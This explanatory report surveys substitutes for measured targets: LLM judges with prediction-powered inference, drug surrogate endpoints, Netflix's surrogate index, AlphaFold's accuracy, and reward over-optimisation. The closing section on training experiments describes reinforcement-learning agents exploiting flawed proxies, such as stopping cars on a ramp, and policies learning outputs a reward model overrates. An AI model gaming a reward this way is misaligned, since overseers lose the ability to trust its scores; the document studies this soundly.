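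A better formula would not get around this, at least when both scores only mark an answer right or wrong. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove that no unbiased estimator can have lower variance than PPI++ if it uses only the two sets of scores and ignores the content of the questions. The proof uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimators.

The correlations from the UK's research assessment therefore imply modest savings. In clinical medicine, where the trained models did best, the correlation of 0.56 would make 500 panel ratings as informative as at most 728 ratings without the model. In art and design, where the correlation was 0.03, the model would add the equivalent of less than one rating, and the noise in λ would probably leave the funder slightly worse off.

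### Judges no better than the models they judge

People often want to evaluate a new model that may be better than any available judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove that the gain is then at most a factor of two. More precisely, if the judge's verdicts match the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model answers correctly, then ρ² is at most 0.5.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 90 right, and a judge grades those answers with 90% accuracy. In a favourable case, the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers but also rejects 10 right ones. Only half of its rejections are correct, so ρ² is 0.44 and the gain is a factor of 1.8. If the judge instead accepts 5 of the wrong answers and rejects 5 of the right ones, its accuracy is still 90% but the gain falls to 1.25. The gain is limited in both cases because the judge makes as many mistakes as the model it is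 checking.

The limit is even lower when one model is strictly better than another, meaning it correctly answers every question the weaker one does, plus others. If the weaker model provides the answer key for yes-or-no questions, the gain is at most 1.125.

Scoring models against a judge's answers can also put them in the wrong order. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets those 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 10 more. Marked against the judge's answers, A loses 5 points for the questions that it got right and the judge got wrong, and B loses 10. So A scores 95, B scores 90, and the judge itself would score 100, although their true scores are 85, 90 and 80.

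To illustrate this, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. They took Claude Sonnet's answers and corrected enough mistakes to create imaginary models that were 5 and 10 points better. GPT-4, which was 84% accurate, ranked them in reverse order. They also had Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, judge the ten best real models on a public leaderboard in July 2024. It got much of the ranking wrong but didn't fully reverse it.

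### Why agreement is a poor guide

Users of judge models often defend them by reporting their rate of agreement with human experts. For the judges used with MT-Bench, a test of chatbots' answers, the rate was 85%. But 85% agreement is compatible with a bias of 15 points in either direction. If a model is right 70% of the time, a judge that errs only by accepting wrong answers could score it at 85%, and one that errs only by rejecting right answers could score it at 55%.

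The same judge may overrate one model and underrate another. With 85% agreement on every model, its ranking is therefore guaranteed to be correct only for models more than 30 points apart. The best models often differ by a few points or less, and Dorner and colleagues calculate that guaranteeing their order would require over 99% agreement on each one.

High agreement doesn't guarantee that PPI will help either. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a judge approves 90% of its answers at random. The judge has no bias and agrees with the truth 82% of the time, but its verdicts contain no information about which answers are right.

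Conversely, a judge with low agreement can be useful if its errors don't depend on which model it is judging. In a simulation, Dorner and colleagues replaced 40% of the correct MMLU answers with random wrong ones, and the ranking of models barely changed. Reporting how often a judge accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones seems more informative than reporting agreement, since these two rates and the model's accuracy together determine both the bias and the correlation.

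### What happened on real benchmarks

Dorner and colleagues also calculated the largest possible gain on existing benchmarks. On MMLU, they used GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges. The gain stayed below two, often well below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, they compared GPT-4's preferences between pairs of answers with the majority preferences of experts. The gain approached two for some of the six models but never reached it.

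A judge can give more information by reporting its confidence as well as its verdict. When Llama 3.1 405B reported a probability for each answer, the gain increased for every model. It stayed below two for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was stronger than the judge, and for GPT-4, which was slightly weaker, but slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge. Splitting MMLU into its 57 subjects didn't help much. When Claude judged GPT-4, the gain exceeded two in only six subjects.

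All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Today's judges are much better, but so are the models people most want to evaluate, and the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it evaluates.

Other experiments have found gains of a similar size. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Yosef and colleagues, 2024) estimated the accuracy of five image classifiers, using each classifier's own confidence as the cheap score. It also evaluated seven models that predict the effects of protein mutations, using the predictions of another such model as the cheap score. In both cases, PPI++ gave estimates as precise as those from about 50% more true labels. In the protein experiment, the unweighted version did worse than the true labels alone. The gain was 20 to 25% in estimating chatbots' relative strength from 3,355 comparisons of their answers, with GPT-4 as the judge.

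### How many true labels to buy

Boyeau and colleagues take the number of true labels as given and only choose λ, so their method doesn't tell the funder how many ratings to buy. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, do address this. They assume that a cheap "weak" rating of a case costs c_g, an expensive "strong" one costs c_h, and more cases are always available. Every case gets the weak rating, and a randomly chosen fraction π also gets the strong one. The best fraction is

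π = √[ (c_g/c_h) × MSE / (Var(T) − MSE) ]

MSE is the average squared difference between the two ratings. If it is close to or above Var(T), the weak ratings aren't worth using and π is 1.

Suppose the funder's model costs a hundredth as much per paper as the panel, and the funder has already subtracted the average error of 0.20 from the model's scores. MSE is then 0.33 and Var(T) is 0.64, so π is about 0.10, and the funder should have the panel rate one paper in ten. Reaching any given precision this way would cost about 62% as much as using panel ratings alone. Even if the model were free, it would still cost 52% as much, because the correlation limits the saving.

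The funder can do better if it knows where the model is likely to be wrong. Under the best policy, it buys a strong rating for a paper with a probability proportional to the square root of the model's expected squared error on that paper, and always buys one when the expected squared error is above some threshold. To keep the estimate unbiased, the funder divides each correction by the probability of buying it. If a paper had a 20% chance of going to the panel, its correction counts five times.

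Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on 1,073 comparisons between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 from Chatbot Arena. To estimate GPT-4's win rate to within about 5 percentage points, their method needed about 40% of the budget that strong ratings alone required. When they kept only the cases that looked easiest or hardest, the method needed about 50%.

However, the strong ratings in this experiment came from Gemini 1.5 Flash, not from people. The weak rater was a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, trained to predict Gemini's verdicts. The weak ratings were therefore synthetic ground truth for Gemini's opinion, and the 60% saving doesn't show how much human labour the method would save. The researchers also tried the method on human judgements of whether a system's answers were correct and supported by a cited document. It again beat using strong ratings alone, but choosing cases by their expected error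 was only slightly better than choosing at random. The weak rater's estimates of its own uncertainty didn't vary much and were often wrong.

More recent work spreads a budget over several tasks or several judges. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye and Lyu, 2026) shows how to learn which tasks benefit most from human labels while collecting them. This saved up to 22.7% of the labels in one comparison with an even split and 4.5% in another. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) shows how to choose a suitable set of models for each case and collect true labels where those models remain uncertain.

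### Judges that reason and judges with easier tasks

The limit of two applies when the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model it evaluates. If it makes only a fraction ε as many, the limit rises to 2/ε. A judge that makes half as many mistakes could therefore reduce the number of true labels needed by up to a factor of four. Letting the judge reason for longer may be one way to make it this accurate.

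Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether solutions to maths problems contained errors, and recorded its verdict after 125, 250, 375 and 500 words of reasoning. Longer reasoning made the verdicts correlate better with the truth, though the improvement levelled off after about 500 words, and it did not generally reduce their bias. PPI can subtract that bias and benefit from the higher correlation, but reporting the raw verdicts still gives a biased answer. In another experiment, on human preferences between chatbots, Gemini 2.5 Pro without extended reasoning correlated no better with people's choices than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash.

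A judge can also make fewer mistakes because its task is easier. For instance, recognising a correct fact is often easier than recalling it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes a similar gap in language models, which are better at checking outputs than producing them.

How much easier the task is depends partly on the judge's method. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports tests of OSVerify, which splits proof checking between a proposer and a validator. The tests used deliberately weak models and allowed them to reject at most 5% of valid proofs. On one set of 200 proofs, a plain judge caught 54% of the invalid ones and OSVerify caught 85%. If each rejected exactly 5% of the valid proofs, the formula for the largest gain gives 1.2 for the plain judge and 1.8 for OSVerify.

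After the researchers trained the validator on labelled examples of errors, it caught 90% of invalid proofs for problems from the Putnam mathematics competition. By the same calculation, each true label would then be worth up to 3.5 true labels. On harder problems from mathematical research, the validator caught 62%, which lowers that figure to 1.5.

Judge models can therefore beat the factor of two under some conditions, but those conditions are least likely to hold for the hardest work. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that larger judges did not help in some situations, including when they checked solutions from strong models.

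### Reusing a correction

Because the average error can differ between models, a developer who wants to compare ten models with PPI needs true labels for each of them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) presents a correction that could be cheaper, which Rogan and Gladen devised in 1978 for medical screening:

accuracy = (share approved − false approval rate) / (true approval rate − false approval rate)

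If a judge approves 90% of right answers, 30% of wrong ones and 66% of a model's answers overall, the model's accuracy is (66 − 30)/(90 − 30) = 60%. The developer could measure the judge's approval rates for right and wrong answers once and reuse them for every model, provided the rates are the same for each model.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what can happen when a judge's error rates differ between the models being compared. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and applying a shared correction to both models widened that gap to 33 points. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9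 points. Even a suitable correction can therefore be unreliable when the judge is poor.

A compromise is to reuse a correction but test it on each new model. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) uses a small labelled sample to convert cheap scores to the scale of the expensive ones, then uses a few labels from each policy to check whether the conversion still holds. With expensive labels for 5% of the cases, this method ordered 99% of pairs of policies correctly at a fourteenth of the cost. The result is consistent with the factor of two, which applies to unbiased estimates of one model's score. Much of the saving presumably comes from using the same conversion for several policies and from needing only their order.

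### What the correction leaves alone

PPI removes the average difference between the cheap score and the label, but not the difference between the label and the target. Any favouritism in the panel's ratings stays in the corrected average, and the narrow confidence interval makes that average look more trustworthy than it is. Experiments that treat a strong model's judgments as ground truth have the same limitation.

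The correction also applies to averages, not individual cases, so a funder choosing which papers to reward would choose the same ones as before. Those papers may have a larger average error than the rest, as in the regressional form of Goodhart's law. To estimate their average quality, the funder would need ratings of a random sample of them.

Finally, the theory assumes that nobody is optimising against the score. Training a policy to score well with a judge model changes the kinds of answers the judge scores, so the average error measured before training may greatly understate the error afterwards. Fresh labels can reveal this, and the check used by Landesberg and Narayan did flag a deliberately adversarial policy. Fresh labels correct the developer's estimate of how good the policy is, but they don't prevent over-optimisation, because subtracting the same average error from every reward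 doesn't change which answers earn the most.

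## Field comparisons of the substitute with the measured outcome

Doctors, technology companies and structural biologists have sometimes relied on a substitute where someone also measured the target. These cases show how often the substitute was right, although the scoring differs between fields. A drug trial gives a single result for one treatment, whereas comparing a predicted protein structure with the measured one gives an error for every atom.

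### The arrhythmia trial

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die suddenly if their hearts often produced premature beats. Some drugs suppressed these beats, but nobody knew whether they also prevented deaths. Investigators began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) in 1987 to find out.

The investigators recruited patients who had at least six premature beats an hour and mild symptoms or none, and first looked for a drug that suppressed each patient's beats. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), they succeeded with 1,727 of 2,309 patients, and randomly assigned only those patients to an active drug or a placebo. This design favored the proxy, since every patient in the drug group had already shown the desired suppression.

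After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. The drugs multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). They also increased the events they were supposed to prevent, with 33 patients on the drugs dying of arrhythmia or surviving a cardiac arrest, compared with 9 on placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial because of the excess deaths. The final count in NEJM Journal Watch (1991) was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. A follow-up trial of the third drug ended in 1992 for the same reason, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*.

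Premature beats were a sign of danger, and the drugs did suppress them. The placebo patients presumably had more premature beats, yet fewer of them died, so the drugs must have done harm that counting the beats did not detect. The investigators still could not explain the extra deaths when they published their final results.

CAST tested a few drugs in a narrow group of patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review, argues that doctors later extended CAST's result to other heart conditions, such as stable coronary artery disease, without direct evidence. So the finding that these drugs increase deaths may itself be unreliable for patients unlike those in the trial.

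### Cancer drugs approved on surrogate endpoints

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves most cancer drugs based on surrogate endpoints. The most common are the response rate, which is the share of patients whose tumours shrink by at least 30%, and progression-free survival, which is the time until the tumour grows or the patient dies. The target is usually overall survival, which is how long patients live.

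Elbaz, Haslam and Prasad (2024), in *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals*, traced 392 approvals from 2006 to early 2023. Researchers later tested 147 of the surrogate-based approvals for an effect on survival. Patients lived longer in 38 cases (26%), while the other 109 had yet to show a benefit. Another 130 approvals had not been tested this way. The counting method favored the drugs, because one positive trial counted as a benefit even if other trials were negative.

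Other samples give higher figures. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, examined 90 accelerated approvals, which the FDA grants based on a surrogate, on condition that the company runs a confirmatory trial. They found a survival benefit for 27, no benefit for 30 and no clear answer for 33, so the surrogate correctly predicted a survival benefit in 47% of the 57 clear cases. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* reports a significant effect on survival in 34 of 102 confirmatory trials. AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) describes a study in which 43% of 46 drugs had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life after more than five years.

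These figures probably understate how often the drugs work. A trial can miss a real benefit because it is too small or too short, or because patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their cancer grows. The figures also cover only drugs that did well on the surrogate, so they leave out any that barely shrank tumours but would have prolonged life.

The confirmatory step often doesn't measure the target either. In Naci and colleagues' sample, the FDA converted 51 accelerated approvals to regular ones and relied on a surrogate again in 26 of them.

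But the same surrogates have sometimes identified excellent drugs. Naci and colleagues cite imatinib, which reached patients with chronic myeloid leukaemia early and greatly improved their survival. They also estimate that early access to new melanoma drugs gave 21,695 older Americans 34,965 more years of life, or about 1.6 years each, mostly because of nivolumab. For breast cancer, they estimate that 31,245 patients gained 1,648 years, or about 19 days each.

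That contrast exaggerates the difference between the surrogates. Three of the six breast cancer approvals turned out to prolong life, but the FDA took more than twice as long to settle the status of the ones that didn't, so more patients took them. The researchers also assumed the melanoma approval with the largest benefit for any nivolumab patient whose records did not show which one applied. Still, Edward Cliff, who co-wrote the study of 46 drugs, expressed a similar view to The Hospitalist (2024), saying that surrogate markers work well in some cancers and not in others.

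### Two hundred tests at Netflix

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports a field test at Netflix of the surrogate index, a model that predicts a long-term outcome from short-term measures. In the 200 experiments, the company had randomly assigned members to different versions of its personalisation algorithms. For each of the 1,098 altered versions, the researchers compared the measured effect on an outcome averaged over 63 days with the effect that the surrogate index predicted from the first 14 days.

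The model was a linear function of each day's value of the outcome itself. The researchers fitted it either to the same members' behaviour before the experiment or to data from a similar experiment, and both methods worked about equally well. On average, the predicted effects matched the measured ones, though very large discrepancies were more common than they would be under a normal distribution.

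Zhang and colleagues report that the index and the 63-day measurement led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. About 79% of the versions had no significant effect after 63 days, so this is only about 16 percentage points better than predicting no significant effect for every version. They also report that the index showed no significant effect for 86.5% of versions. If the 79% and 86.5% figures are right, agreement can't have been higher than 92.5%, which is below the reported 95%.

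The figures for launches are more informative. Of the versions the index would have recommended, 79% had a significantly positive effect after 63 days (the precision). It would have recommended 65% of all the versions with such an effect (the recall), and none that were significantly harmful after 63 days. Some of the disagreement is probably chance, since the 63-day effects are themselves noisy estimates.

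The 65% figure may be good enough if Netflix uses the time it saves to run more experiments. It would need about 1/0.65 = 1.54 times as many to find as many successful changes as before, and with two-week experiments it could run up to four times as many. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the faster cycle is probably worthwhile, assuming that extra experiments cost little and the additional ideas are as good as the existing ones.

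The conditions favoured the index. The first 14 days are part of the 63-day average, so the index already contained 22% of the period it was predicting. Two months is also a short time for a subscription business, and all the experiments changed the same kind of thing. The industry experts in the workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues expected simple indices like this one to do worse for new products, radical changes and rare purchases such as travel bookings.

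*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix researchers developed a newer proxy metric with data from 123 past experiments, chosen for their similarity to the future experiments the metric was meant for. Netflix has since computed the metric for 257 experiments, which shows that the company adopted it but doesn't establish that it is accurate.

### AlphaFold against experiment

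Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold to predict a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, using structures that other scientists had determined by experiment. AlphaFold's predictions are therefore a trained approximation of experimental results, which can take months or years to obtain.

*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared AlphaFold's predictions with crystallographic data. Crystallographers fire X-rays at a crystal, calculate a map of where the electrons are, and fit a model of the atoms to the map. Earlier comparisons had mostly used the fitted models, so a mismatch could have come from an error in the model. This study also used 102 high-quality maps computed without information from the fitted models. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the predictions' average correlation with these maps was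 0.56, compared with 0.86 for the fitted models.

AlphaFold gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. The table shows how far AlphaFold placed each amino acid's central carbon atom from its position in the crystallographer's model. Distances are in ångströms (Å), and bonded carbon atoms are typically about 1.5 Å apart.

| AlphaFold's confidence | Median error | Errors over 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
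| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein in two different crystals | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The last row matters because proteins are flexible, and two experiments on the same protein don't agree perfectly either. Even AlphaFold's most confident predictions differed from the experimental structures about twice as much as two crystal structures of the same protein typically differ from each other.

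AlphaFold was also less reliable on smaller details, such as the side chains of amino acids, which largely determine what a protein binds to. Among amino acids with a confidence of at least 70, 7% of the predicted side chains were clearly incompatible with the experimental data, compared with 2% when Terwilliger and colleagues used one crystal structure to predict another. AlphaFold did no better on the parts that scientists cared about most. Of 733 amino acids that the original papers on these proteins mentioned by name, 53 (also 7%) were clearly wrong.

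An error of 1 Å makes little difference to someone comparing distantly related proteins, but it could mislead someone working out how a drug fits into a protein's binding pocket.

The sample was also easier to predict than most proteins. AlphaFold's confidence was above 90 for 86% of the sample's amino acids, but for only 36% of those in all human proteins. In human proteins, 42% fall below 70. If the error rates in the table held for human proteins, the share of errors over 2 Å would rise from 13% to a little over 40%. This estimate is rough because the sample contained few low-confidence amino acids, and many low-confidence regions probably have no fixed structure to predict.

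### What the confidence score does and does not warn of

The confidence score is a trained approximation too. *Fold or flop* explains that a separate part of the network learns to predict how closely the distances between nearby atoms will match those in the experimental structure. Its predictions are fairly accurate. Terwilliger and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.76 between predicted and actual accuracy, with no overall bias. A biologist who sees a score of 60 should expect a large error.

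But a high score doesn't rule out an error, as the 10% in the first row of the table shows. The score was trained to predict local accuracy, so it doesn't show whether a structure that is right in each region is bent as a whole. In the parts with a confidence above 70, the typical error was 0.1 Å for distances between atoms 4 to 8 Å apart, but 0.7 Å for distances between atoms about 50 Å apart.

A high score also doesn't mean that the protein has only one shape. Some proteins switch between two different folds. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, combined more than 280,000 predictions from several versions of AlphaFold and reported a success rate of only 35%, with some successes due to memorised training structures. *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched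 conformations* notes that these methods tend to predict one shape accurately and confidently but often miss the other. *AlphaFold2 has more to learn about protein energy landscapes* found that the confidence scores selected against the alternative shapes, so choosing the most confident predictions can make such misses more likely.

Newer models, including AlphaFold3, predict the structure of a protein together with a small molecule bound to it, such as a drug. In *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026) tested seven of these models, with 25 predictions for each combination of protein and molecule. The prediction with the highest confidence was correct 60.4% of the time, and one chosen at random was correct 58.6% of the time. The gap is small partly because in three-quarters of cases the 25 predictions were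 either all right or all wrong, so the choice made no difference.

Confidence was somewhat more useful for deciding whether to trust the chosen prediction. Given one correct and one incorrect prediction, the correct one had the higher confidence about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure ranged from 61% to 84% across the seven models. Broster and colleagues got 87% by instead measuring how closely the 25 predictions agreed. Even close agreement doesn't prove that a prediction is correct, because a model can produce the same wrong answer 25 times.

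### Do the two kinds fail in different ways?

Much of this evidence fits the expectation that a proxy fails when a new kind of intervention changes its link to the target, and that a trained approximation fails on cases unlike its training data. Premature heartbeats predicted death until doctors used drugs to suppress them. The Netflix index did well on a set of very similar interventions. IPT Online's *Co-Folding Models* reports that accuracy on the 2,600 structures from which Broster and colleagues drew their cases fell almost linearly as the structures became less like the training data, to about 20% for the most novel.

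The cancer results fit less well. Naci and colleagues describe the association between the usual surrogates and survival as weak to moderate. A weak proxy will often be wrong even if its link to the target doesn't change, and this is enough to explain many of the disappointing drugs.

Not all of AlphaFold's errors come from unfamiliar proteins. When it misses the second shape of a fold-switching protein, the cause may be label error, since an experimental structure normally records only the shape the protein took in one crystal. Adding structures of the missing shapes to the training data might help.

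AlphaFold has also succeeded on cases far from its training data. Crystallographers often need an approximate structure before they can interpret their X-ray data, and *AlphaFold two years on* reports that AlphaFold supplied one in cases where every known structure had failed, including a protein with an entirely new fold. These published successes show that AlphaFold can sometimes extrapolate, but not how often such attempts fail. AlphaFold3 also placed about 70% of 489 newly tested molecules correctly on a protein from the COVID-19 virus, and did about as well on molecules unlike any in its training data. However, structures of that protein with other molecules were already public. A test case can therefore differ from the training data in several ways, and only some of them may affect accuracy.

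A model trained on the records of untreated patients could have failed in CAST as the proxy did, like the funder's model trained only on papers written before the citation bonus. This problem doesn't arise for AlphaFold, because proteins don't change shape in response to how scientists predict them. Its good record is therefore weak evidence that trained approximations are safer than proxies for judging interventions.

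### Why past success does not certify the next intervention

An intervention's effect on the target can be divided into two parts:

effect on target = β × (effect on substitute) + γ

The first part is the effect predicted from the substitute, where β converts a change in the substitute into a change in the target. The second part, γ, is everything else the intervention does to the target. Researchers can estimate β and the usual size of γ from past interventions, but every new intervention has its own γ, and in CAST that effect was lethal.

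*Pathologic Complete Response and Survival in Rectal Cancer* says that a surrogate has to correlate with survival at two levels. At the patient level, people who do better on the surrogate should live longer. At the trial level, treatments that improve the surrogate more should prolong life more. The patient-level correlation is much easier to check, because a single trial may contain hundreds of patients but provides only one comparison of two treatments.

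*Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* describes the thresholds that Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care has set for judging surrogates at the trial level. The institute considers a surrogate highly reliable if the whole 95% confidence interval for the correlation lies at or above 0.85, and invalid if the whole interval lies at or below 0.70.

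Even with a correlation of 0.85, γ can be large. Suppose effects on survival are normally distributed across past trials, and the surrogate predicts a benefit of half a standard deviation for a new drug. The typical size of γ is then √(1 − 0.85²) = 0.53 standard deviations, so the drug has a 17% chance of doing nothing or shortening life. With a correlation of 0.70, the chance is 24%.

That calculation assumes the new drug resembles the old ones. If it works by a different mechanism, the usual size of γ may be no guide. The same prostate cancer paper recommends validating a surrogate separately for each class of drug and each stage in the sequence of treatments. Cancer type matters too. One newer surrogate, PFS2, is the time until the cancer has progressed on the next treatment as well. *Progression-free survival 2 (PFS2) as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival* (Filis, Filis and colleagues,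 2026) reports that earlier analyses had found PFS2 sufficiently correlated with survival, but none had looked specifically at breast cancer, so the paper undertakes a new analysis.

The absence of harmful launch recommendations at Netflix is similarly limited evidence. The index showed a significant effect, good or bad, for about 150 of the 1,098 versions. Even if all 150 had been recommended for launch, a true harmful rate of 2% would still produce no harmful launches about 5% of the time. The actual number was smaller, and versions tested in the same experiment share a comparison group, so the evidence is weaker than that. It also applies only to changes like the ones Netflix tested. If teams begin choosing changes because they raise the figures for the first two weeks, future experiments may no longer resemble those 200.

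## Training experiments: what happens when a model is optimised against a substitute

Reinforcement learning optimises against a substitute much harder than a team does when it picks website changes by their effect on one. A policy produces many outputs, the substitute scores each one, and training makes the policy more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well. After thousands of rounds, the policy may have learned to produce the kind of output the substitute overrates. Over-optimisation begins when the target starts to fall while the substitute's score keeps rising.

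To observe this, researchers have to know the target throughout training. Some use simulations in which they write down the true goal. Others use a gold judge, a strong model whose verdicts define the target for the experiment.

### Handwritten proxies and stronger agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote a true reward for each task and nine flawed proxies in total. They trained agents on the proxies, using neural networks whose sizes varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and measured how much true reward each agent earned.

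With five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned less true reward, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden. One of the four used average speed as a proxy for short commutes, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation. Small networks let cars merge from the on-ramp, and only larger ones learned to exploit the proxy by stopping cars there. A developer who had tested only small networks would have had little warning of the drop.

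The insulin example is more debatable. The proxy was the patient's health risk, and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used so much insulin that the treatment cost more. A patient who could afford the insulin might well prefer the lower risk at the higher cost, so this counts as a failure only because the researchers chose cost as the true goal.

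The type of flaw seems to matter. Four of the nine proxies included the right terms with the wrong weights, and only one of these reduced the true reward as networks grew. The other five measured something different from the goal, or only part of it, such as the speed of cars near the merge, and four of these reduced the true reward. But nine proxies are a small sample, and one misweighted proxy that looked harmless as networks grew did reduce the true reward when the agent trained for longer.

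Pan and colleagues also checked whether the proxies were simply bad ones by measuring the correlation between proxy and true reward early in training and again when the proxy reward was highest. Training lowered the correlation but usually left it strongly positive, even where the true reward had fallen. Average speed was the only proxy with a negative correlation.

The target can fall while its correlation with the proxy stays positive, because the correlation only compares runs of the same agent with one another. The citation bonus likewise lowers average quality without changing the correlation between citations and quality. A developer who monitors only the correlation can therefore miss the decline.

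### A gold judge in place of people

Developers often train language models on a learned reward instead of a handwritten one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy trains on the reward model's scores. The reward model is a trained approximation of those people's preferences. Measuring over-optimisation directly would be very expensive because people would have to compare answers at every stage of many training runs.

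In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

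They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the policy itself. To put both on one scale, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if a new policy behaves exactly like the original and grows as it produces outputs that the original rarely would. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed these curves:

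best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial benefit of optimisation and β how strongly over-optimisation lowers the score. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers, and returns to its starting level when d = 4. Halving β doubles both the height of the peak and the value of d where it occurs. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

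Larger reward models had a smaller β, so policies could gain more before over-optimisation set in. More labels also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but making four passes over the same comparisons was no better than making one.

Unlike Pan and colleagues, Gao and colleagues found that larger policies did not over-optimise more. But they tried only two sizes, and doubted that either was capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately. They also found that, in their setting, penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

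Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall in the gold score to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may score longer answers higher without limit, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after the extra length stops helping. Random error in the reward model can't easily explain the fall, because error that behaves like luck in citations would shrink the gains but not reverse them.

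Over-optimisation also occurs in direct alignment methods, which train the policy on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality.

### An accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

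Early in training, a reward model can also fail by giving nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a policy learns from differences between the scores of its own outputs. When those differences are tiny, the policy has little to learn from, even if the reward model ranks the outputs correctly.

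Accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, is the share of pairs that it ranks correctly, so it ignores the size of the differences. Razin and colleagues therefore also measure reward variance, the variance of the scores across outputs that the policy currently produces. They prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

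Cutting the variance to a thousandth of its value therefore multiplies this minimum time by ten.

In one experiment, researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on several reward models and used a larger reward model to provide the gold score. Five ordinary reward models ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs correctly. A sixth ranked every pair correctly, but the researchers had built it to give the outputs more similar scores. Training on it raised the gold score much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. After one pass through the data, the rise in the gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, including the deliberately unusual sixth.

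For the first couple of passes, the policy improved faster with one of the imperfect reward models than with the gold judge's scores. With longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and sometimes fell. A trained approximation can therefore give a better training signal than the target itself, but only early in training. This does not apply to best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always best there.

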